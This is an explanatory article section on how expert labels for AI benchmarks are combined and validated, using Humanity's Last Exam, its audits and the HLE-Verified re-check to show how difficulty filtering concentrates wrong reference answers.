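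### Turning several labels into one

Once experts have labelled an item, researchers can combine their labels in several ways, each with its own assumptions.

| Method | What it assumes | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Experts are about equally accurate and make independent mistakes | Most of the panel shares a mistake, or the panel has only two people |
| Dawid–Skene model | A true label exists, each expert has stable error rates, and experts' mistakes are independent | Experts share a misconception, or a minority holds a different but reasonable standard |
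| Adjudication | A right answer exists, and the adjudicator is better placed to find it | The adjudicator relies on the model under test or imposes a personal standard |
| Keeping every label | Differences between labels carry useful information | Many labels are slips, or someone needs a single verdict |

Majority vote is easy to explain and works well against careless mistakes, but it needs at least three experts. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two, so any disagreement in those cases was a tie.

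The Dawid–Skene model, from the late 1970s, gives more weight to experts who seem more accurate. Unlike Cooke's weighting, it doesn't need seed questions, because it estimates accuracy from the pattern of agreement. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos of people as bored, confused or engaged, sets out the procedure:

1. Make a first guess at the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
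2. Treat those guesses as true, and estimate how often each expert gives each label when the truth is "correct" and when it is "wrong".
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the most likely true label of each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula behind step 3. The probability that an item's true label is *k* is proportional to

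π*ₖ* × θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θ*ₘ*

where π*ₖ* is the share of all items whose true label is *k*, and each θ is the probability that one of the *m* experts would give the label they gave if *k* were true.

Suppose that 80% of answers are correct and that three chemists, judging independently, each approve 95% of the correct ones. Chemist A approves only 10% of wrong answers, while B and C each approve 60%. If A rejects an answer and B and C approve it, the answer is probably wrong. The probability that an answer is correct and gets these votes is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.036. The probability that it is wrong and gets them is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.065. The answer therefore has a 64% chance of being wrong, even though two of the three chemists approved it.

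The calculation multiplies the probabilities because the model assumes that, once the true label is fixed, one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this conditional independence. The assumption often fails in small fields. If B and C share a misconception, the model will overestimate their accuracy and underestimate A's. Including some seed questions would help, because the researcher can fix their true labels. No weighting could have corrected the biology error in EduPanel, since all 12 raters accepted it.

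The model would also have handled the psychiatrists' scores badly. It cannot represent two reasonable standards, so it would have counted C's departures from the other two as errors. C's scores would also have had little influence on the final labels, because C gave nearly every response the same boundaries score.

*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the basic version also does not account for some items being harder than others. An extension called GLAD gives each expert an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). For an expert with an ability of 2, the probability is 88% when the easiness is 1 and 55% when it is 0.1.

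Both versions need a lot of data. On a five-point scale, the Dawid–Skene model has to estimate 20 separate error rates for each expert, which is unrealistic if the expert has rated only 40 items. It has to estimate only two per expert if the ratings are just "correct" and "wrong".

Adjudication suits disputes about facts, because the adjudicator can look for evidence that the experts missed. It can also take little work, since two experts who disagree on 15% of 200 answers leave only 30 to settle. But the result depends on what the adjudicator sees. In EduPanel, a single researcher set the final scores after reading the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI judge's comments. The AI judge's scores differed from these final scores by an average of 0.55 points, but from the experts' own consensus by 0.85. Dong and colleagues sensibly use the second figure as their main comparison.

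Keeping every label makes most sense when professional standards differ. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they begin, so that researchers can report results for each approach. They also suggest having people review the most disputed kinds of response when an AI system is in use.

Researchers who keep every label can also see how much disagreement an average hides. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed human ratings of software, including the short notes programmers write to describe a change. Six people had rated each note from 0 to 4, and on nearly half the notes their scores differed by at least two points.

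AI judges appeared to do better than people on some of these disputed items, but the comparison favoured the AI. Researchers had compared the AI with the median of all the human scores, which smooths out individual differences, but had compared people with one another. When He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the others, the AI's advantage on the notes shrank. In another dataset, a human rater put in the AI's place showed the same apparent advantage, because the researchers had selected items on which the other raters happened to disagree, which made those raters look worse.

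An oversight experiment can have the same flaw if it uses the questions on which experts disagreed and non-experts then match the majority label surprisingly often. A fairer test would hold out one expert at a time, score that expert and the non-experts against the remaining experts' labels, and report results separately for disputed and undisputed questions.

A developer that keeps every label still has to choose a standard, because a model can give a suicidal user only one response, which either includes C's explicit reminder or leaves it out. The developer can at least publish the rule it chose and the share of its experts who disagreed.

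## What makes an answer expert-validated

A dataset normally records one reference answer for each question, however much the experts argued over it, and users may learn only that the answer is "expert-validated". For the phthalocyanine question, that could mean that a chemist wrote the answer, that a second chemist read the solution and saw nothing wrong, or that the second chemist worked out the answer alone and got the same result. The third is much better evidence that the answer is correct than the other two.

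| What has happened | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The author vouches for the answer | A specialist believes it | The author's slips and misconceptions remain |
| A reviewer read the author's rationale | Someone else could have seen gaps and slips | A persuasive argument can mislead the reviewer too |
| A validator solved the question without seeing the answer | A second person reached it independently | The validator may share the author's misconception |
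| Several validators agreed, each working alone | Coincidence becomes very unlikely | They may all share the misconception |
| Experts settled a dispute, and the author could reply | Evidence that one person missed comes to light | The author has a stake in the result, and others may defer |
| Published research supports the answer | Support comes from people outside the project | The source may be wrong, or about a slightly different case |
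| A proof or experiment establishes the answer | The answer no longer depends on opinion | The proof or experiment may address a slightly different question |

The table lists evidence only roughly in order from weaker to stronger. One clean measurement of a phthalocyanine's spectrum is stronger evidence than five chemists' opinions of it, but a citation to a paper on a different molecule may be weaker than the answer of one chemist who solves the question alone.

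### What one agreement is worth

Suppose a reference answer has a 90% chance of being right before anyone checks it. A validator who hasn't seen it then solves the question. If the reference answer is right, the validator reaches it 80% of the time. If it is wrong, the validator makes the same mistake 10% of the time. When the two answers match, the chance that the reference answer is right rises to

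0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.72 / 0.73 = 98.6%

If a second validator, working independently, also reaches the same answer, it rises to 0.576 / 0.577, or 99.8%.

Each match multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 8, which is the 80% chance of matching a right answer divided by the 10% chance of matching a wrong one. This multiplier depends on the form of the question. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so a validator who errs 20% of the time matches a wrong reference answer 20% of the time, and a match multiplies the odds by only 4. If the answer is a seven-digit number, two people who make independent mistakes will almost never agree, so a match is much stronger evidence.

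Reading the rationale for an answer usually gives a reviewer less evidence that it is right than solving the question does. If 90% of answers are right, and a reviewer approves 95% of the right ones but also 60% of the wrong ones because the arguments for them look sound, only about 93% of the approved answers will be right.

In the original example, if a validator reaches a different answer, the chance that the reference answer is right falls from 90% to 67%. The reference answer is still probably right, so the disagreement is a reason to investigate the question rather than delete it.

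On very hard questions, validators often can't reach the answer. If they reach a right reference answer only 30% of the time and repeat a wrong one 5% of the time, a match still raises the chance that the reference answer is right from 90% to 98%. But validators will match only about 28% of the reference answers. The rest stay unconfirmed, even though most of them are probably right.

All these figures assume that validators make mistakes independently. The next table keeps the original numbers but assumes that some of the wrong reference answers come from a misconception all validators share, so they always repeat the mistake.

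| Share of wrong answers due to the shared misconception | Chance of being right after one match | After two matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| A fifth | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| Half | 92.9% | 91.9% |

If a fifth of the errors are shared, a second validator's agreement adds almost no evidence that the answer is right, and if half are shared, it makes the answer slightly less likely to be right. Validators repeat a shared misconception every time but reach a right answer only 80% of the time, so perfect agreement begins to suggest a shared mistake. A researcher who suspects such a mistake would learn more from an experiment than from a third validator in the same group.

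### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Humanity's Last Exam had far less checking than two unaided validators per question. Its organisers, the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the contractor firm Scale AI, invited anyone to submit questions instead of hiring experts by the hour. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

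Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which credits them as authors alongside the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, but the author list also includes many independent researchers and people affiliated with two schools. Authorship proved valuable, since *Nature* published the final paper.

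Each author supplied a question, a short answer that software could grade, and a detailed rationale. The question had to be original, with one unambiguous answer that nobody could easily find online. The organisers then tested it on up to six AI models, including GPT-4o and o1. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right because it might have guessed.

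Question writers could revise a question and try again. The organisers encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, for example by suggesting that the writer add more answer options. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose questions in their own fields and scored them from 0 to 5. Each question received one to three reviews in this round, each estimated in the instructions to take three to five minutes. Reviewers had to check whether the answer was plausible, but they could skip this check if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question "would take more than 5 minutes".

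The scoring guide emphasises difficulty and presentation. A question earns a 4 if it needs graduate-level knowledge or is "sufficiently challenging", and a 5 if it is "top-notch and perfect". Reviewers can choose "Unsure" if they doubt the answer, but no score requires them to have confirmed it. A reviewer can therefore follow the instructions and still give a high score to a question with a wrong answer.

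About 6,000 questions remained after this round. For the second, the organisers chose reviewers who had given especially thorough feedback earlier and asked them to score each question again in light of the first reviews. The organisers and these reviewers approved the 2,500 questions now public and a private set for detecting models trained on the public one. So for most questions, "expert-validated" means that someone with a graduate degree read the question and perhaps part of the rationale.

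The organisers made this choice because the questions cover more than 100 subjects, and thorough checks of 13,000 submissions would have cost far more than the prizes. Phan and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and say it led them to launch a "bug bounty" after release, in which the public could report errors. The organisers checked each report, consulting the question's author where appropriate.

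They also removed questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, if a person confirmed that the answer was easy to find. This makes the exam a better test of knowledge and reasoning. But answers that anyone can find in a reliable source are among the easiest to verify, so removing these questions leaves a larger share whose answers depend on the question writer's word.

Mistakes that these checks miss are unlikely to be noticed when models are tested. The organisers use a small model, o3-mini, to compare each response with the reference answer. Its instructions describe the reference answer as "precise and unambiguous" and tell it not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

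### How the difficulty filter concentrates errors

A model may fail a question because the question is hard, or because the reference answer is wrong and the model's answer is right. A filter that keeps only the questions models fail will keep both kinds.

Suppose authors submit 10,000 questions, and 5% have wrong reference answers. Suppose also that the models solve 85% of the sound questions but match only 2% of the wrong reference answers.

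| | Submitted | Models match the reference answer | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right reference answer | 9,500 | 85% | 1,425 |
| Wrong reference answer | 500 | 2% | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,915 |

Of the 1,915 questions that remain, 490, or about 26%, have wrong answers. The question writers were right 95% of the time, but the filter removed most of the questions they had answered correctly and almost none of those they had answered wrong.

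The 5%, 85% and 2% are illustrative, not measurements of Humanity's Last Exam. The example keeps 19% of submissions, the same share as the real filter if each of the 70,000 attempts is counted separately. But many attempts were revised versions of the same question, and the similarity doesn't show how many answers were wrong.

The problem gets worse as models improve. If the models solved half of the sound questions, about 9% of the remaining answers would be wrong, compared with about 51% if they solved 95%. A team that uses the strongest models of late 2026 as its filter therefore needs to validate answers much more carefully than the organisers did with GPT-4o.

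A study of MMLU, the older collection of exam questions, suggests that strong models are often right when they all contradict the answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes how Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could resolve 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

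One question asked what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports. A filter that kept only the questions models fail would have kept this one as a hard economics question because their answers don't match the key.

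Dataset builders could therefore send a question to a specialist whenever several models give the same answer and it differs from the key. EconoTimes reports that an earlier expert review had corrected 85 of the study's answer keys, but the 12 models had unanimously contradicted only 34 of them, so this check alone would have missed 60% of the errors. The check may also be less reliable on harder questions, where models are more likely to share a misconception.

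Builders should validate answers after the filter, not only before it. In the example, 74% of the questions that remain after the filter have right answers. At the earlier rates of 80% and 10%, a match with one unaided validator raises this to 96%, and a match with a second raises it to 99.5%. The reverse order works less well because, if validators first reduced the errors to 1.4%, the same filter would raise them to about 8%.

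### What the audits found

In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit lab that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. FutureHouse concluded that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, and it released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

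One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the reference answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only a few atoms of it, that theory predicts it is a solid, and that geochemists don't count it as terrestrial matter. A model that answered radon, the rarest noble gas that occurs naturally, would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

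One pharmacy question was about how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment, and the reference answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the relevant standard as allowing an hour for vials but requiring immediate use for ampoules. Someone who knew the standard well might have noticed the difference in five minutes, but a reviewer from another branch of medicine probably wouldn't have.

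FutureHouse used its own research tools in the audit, so it has an interest in showing that the tools find errors. Its evidence also varied in strength. It found a source that contradicted the ampoule answer, but for a question about whether adult snakeflies feed on nectar, it mainly reported that it couldn't find good support. The observation could be in an old paper that its search missed.

The organisers had run their own audits before release, on two samples of 200 questions. They recruited people to solve the questions in full. Phan and colleagues call these people students in one place and expert reviewers in another. Auditors, authors and organisers then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the first round, the organisers searched the whole dataset for similar problems, such as open-ended questions and answers that depended on rounding, and removed or revised the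 affected questions. They then drew a new sample and estimated an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public set.

With a sample of 200, chance alone could move that estimate by about five points either way. The name also makes the result sound milder than it is. The participants discussed each case until they agreed, so the 15.4% is presumably the share of questions they agreed were faulty, not the share on which experts merely disagreed.

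In response to FutureHouse, the organisers also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if they counted every question that a single reviewer objected to. They gave three reasons for preferring the lower figure.

They argued that checking these questions takes several experts, because one reviewer sometimes knew a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer the others doubted. This is a good argument, since an answer can easily be more likely right than wrong even when one reviewer disagrees with it. Counting every objection as an error therefore overstates the number of errors. But the question writers had a stake in keeping their questions and knew more about them than most reviewers did, so some reviewers may have backed down when they were right, in which case 18% is too low.

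They also said that some questions deliberately draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily check in the literature. Such questions can test models on material they haven't read, but readers have to trust the contributor's answer unless the contributor supplies the data. A dataset can include these questions if it doesn't label them as independently validated.

Finally, the organisers said that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that reviewers wrongly looked for a perfect answer. But the original instructions told reviewers to require an "objectively correct, univocal answer". Only 24% of the exam's questions are multiple-choice, so the organisers' explanation could account for only some of the disputes.

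The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI add that 15.4% is in line with other well-known benchmarks. The four they cite contain questions about photographs, encyclopedia articles, conversations and everyday sentences that sensible people can often answer differently, so the comparison is not very reassuring for an exam whose questions are supposed to have only one correct answer.

### HLE-Verified

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They assessed each question, answer and rationale separately, because a sound question can have a wrong answer, or a right answer with a bad rationale.

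Outside experts first judged each part, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence. They confirmed a question only if they had positive evidence that the question and answer were sound; finding no fault was not enough. They confirmed 668 questions, or 27%.

Two outside teams then independently proposed repairs to faulty questions, and in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. A repair could not change what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 repaired questions, or 46%. The remaining 689, or 28%, stayed unresolved, each labeled with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to settle it.

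Some repairs fixed plain errors. In one medical case, the patient had complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the reference answer put the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

Another repair is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a "draft" model proposes words and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question was what share the target accepts if both are the same model. The author had answered slightly less than 1, because graphics chips do the two models' calculations differently and get slightly different results. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1, as the theory implies. But an engineer who had run the experiment might well have seen the author's result, and the organisers had asked for questions based on this kind of experience.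 A clearer question would have specified whether it was about the theory or a real chip.

Correcting the questions raised every model's score. The table shows results on text-only questions for four of the models that Zhai and colleagues tested. "Changed questions" are those with a new question or answer.

| Accuracy (%) | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
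| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

The models' ranking stayed the same, and Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, about as much as its competitors. The faulty version therefore identified the same best model, but it understated how often models could answer specialists' questions by around ten points.

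The scores also give a rough estimate of how many questions had serious faults. A model's score should change only on the changed questions, so dividing its overall gain by its gain on those questions gives their share of the set. This share is 26% for GPT-5.2 (9.95 / 38.04), Gemini and Claude, and 29% for DeepSeek. The match with the earlier illustrative calculation is a coincidence. These shares mean that many of the 1,143 repairs must have been to rationales alone, which don't affect scores.

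After the corrections, all four models did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. The difficulty filter could explain this. Models may have failed many of these questions only because the original answers were wrong, and the questions may not be especially hard once corrected.

But AI models also suggested repairs, and the experts who made the final decisions could see them. If the experts sometimes accepted a plausible model answer that was wrong, models that make the same mistake would score higher on the repaired set. The higher scores are therefore weaker evidence of correct repairs than Zhai and colleagues suggest. Specialists who had seen no model's answer could check the repairs by solving a random sample of the repaired questions.

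### Why the error rates differ

The published figures range from 15% to 73%, depending on what counts as a failure.

| Check | Questions | What the figure counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisers' audit | Sample of 200 from all subjects | Faults that remained after the author could reply | 15.4% |
| Organisers' targeted review | Biology, chemistry and health | The same | about 18% |
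| Organisers' targeted review | Biology, chemistry and health | Any reviewer's objection | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answers that published research contradicts | 29% |
| HLE-Verified | Text-only, all subjects | A change to the question or answer | about 26%, as calculated above |
| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 | Unresolved questions | 28% |
| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 | Anything short of confirmation without changes | 73% |

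In chemistry and biology, much of the gap between the organisers' figure and FutureHouse's comes from how they treat objections. When the organisers count every objection, their figure rises from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. The two groups may largely agree on which questions look doubtful but differ on how many of those doubts an author or another specialist can answer.

The 73% includes questions with a sound answer but a flawed rationale, and questions the team lacked the expertise to judge, so it is not an error rate. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Among the engineering and humanities answers they did not confirm, the most common verdict was "uncertain". A question about an ancient inscription, for example, could be unresolved because nobody on the team could read the script.

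Even the 26% includes some questions whose answers were right. In computer science, 95% of the faults in question wording were errors of notation or terminology, such as badly formatted formulas. These errors can mislead a model even when the author's answer is correct.

Probably 15% to 25% of the original questions in Humanity's Last Exam had a fault that could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, even though specialists wrote them and people with graduate degrees reviewed them twice. The benchmark is not unusually bad, since Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, which it describes as "crafted and vetted by expert mathematicians".

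### What a dataset should disclose

A dataset's users can't judge any of this from the word "validated". They need a short record for each question of what its author and validators did. An invented record for the phthalocyanine question might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Author | Synthetic chemist who works on phthalocyanines |
| Basis for the answer | Two published papers and the author's own unpublished spectra |
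| Validators | A phthalocyanine chemist and a spectroscopist, from different research groups |
| What they saw | The question only, until each had recorded an answer |
| Result | The chemist's answer matched, and the spectroscopist's did not |
| Adjudication | The author replied, and the spectroscopist accepted the answer after seeing the spectra |
| Use of AI | Literature search only |
| Status | Confirmed, version 2, after a change to the wording |

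The record can use codes instead of names. It takes a few minutes to fill in during the work but is very hard to reconstruct a year later. It also keeps the spectroscopist's original answer, which a later reader might want if new evidence appears.

HLE-Verified comes close to this. Its records show which part of each question was faulty, what changed and, for unresolved questions, what kind of specialist could help. A researcher can calculate a model's score on the 668 confirmed questions alone, or see whether a result depends on the repaired ones. But the confirmed questions include few from the fields that the team found hard to check, so a score on them is weak evidence of a model's ability in those fields.

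For the dataset as a whole, the owner should report how many questions remained after each stage, which models it used as a filter, and whether experts checked the answers before or after the filter. Users also need to know what question writers stood to gain from an accepted question and how long reviewers spent on it. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam published most of this, including the five-minute rule, so outsiders could see where to look for errors.

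An audit should state how it defines an error, its sample size, the auditors' fields, and the number of objections before and after authors replied. Reporting both numbers, as the organisers did with their 25% and 18%, lets readers decide how much to trust the replies. Ideally, the auditors are independent of the dataset's owner. Anyone could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answers are public, but outsiders can check a private dataset only if its owner gives them access.

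Corrections can also cause confusion. GPT-5.2 scores 33% on one version of the exam and 43% on another, so a researcher who compares an old model's published score with a new model's could mistake a correction for progress. The organisers plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling, which will make this mistake more likely unless everyone states which version they used.

An estimated error rate also helps readers notice when a model has memorised the answers. If 15.4% of the exam's reference answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score about 85%, or between 80% and 90% allowing for the size of the audit sample. A model that scores 95% on the original version must be giving many of the wrong reference answers, and it most likely learned them from the public dataset.
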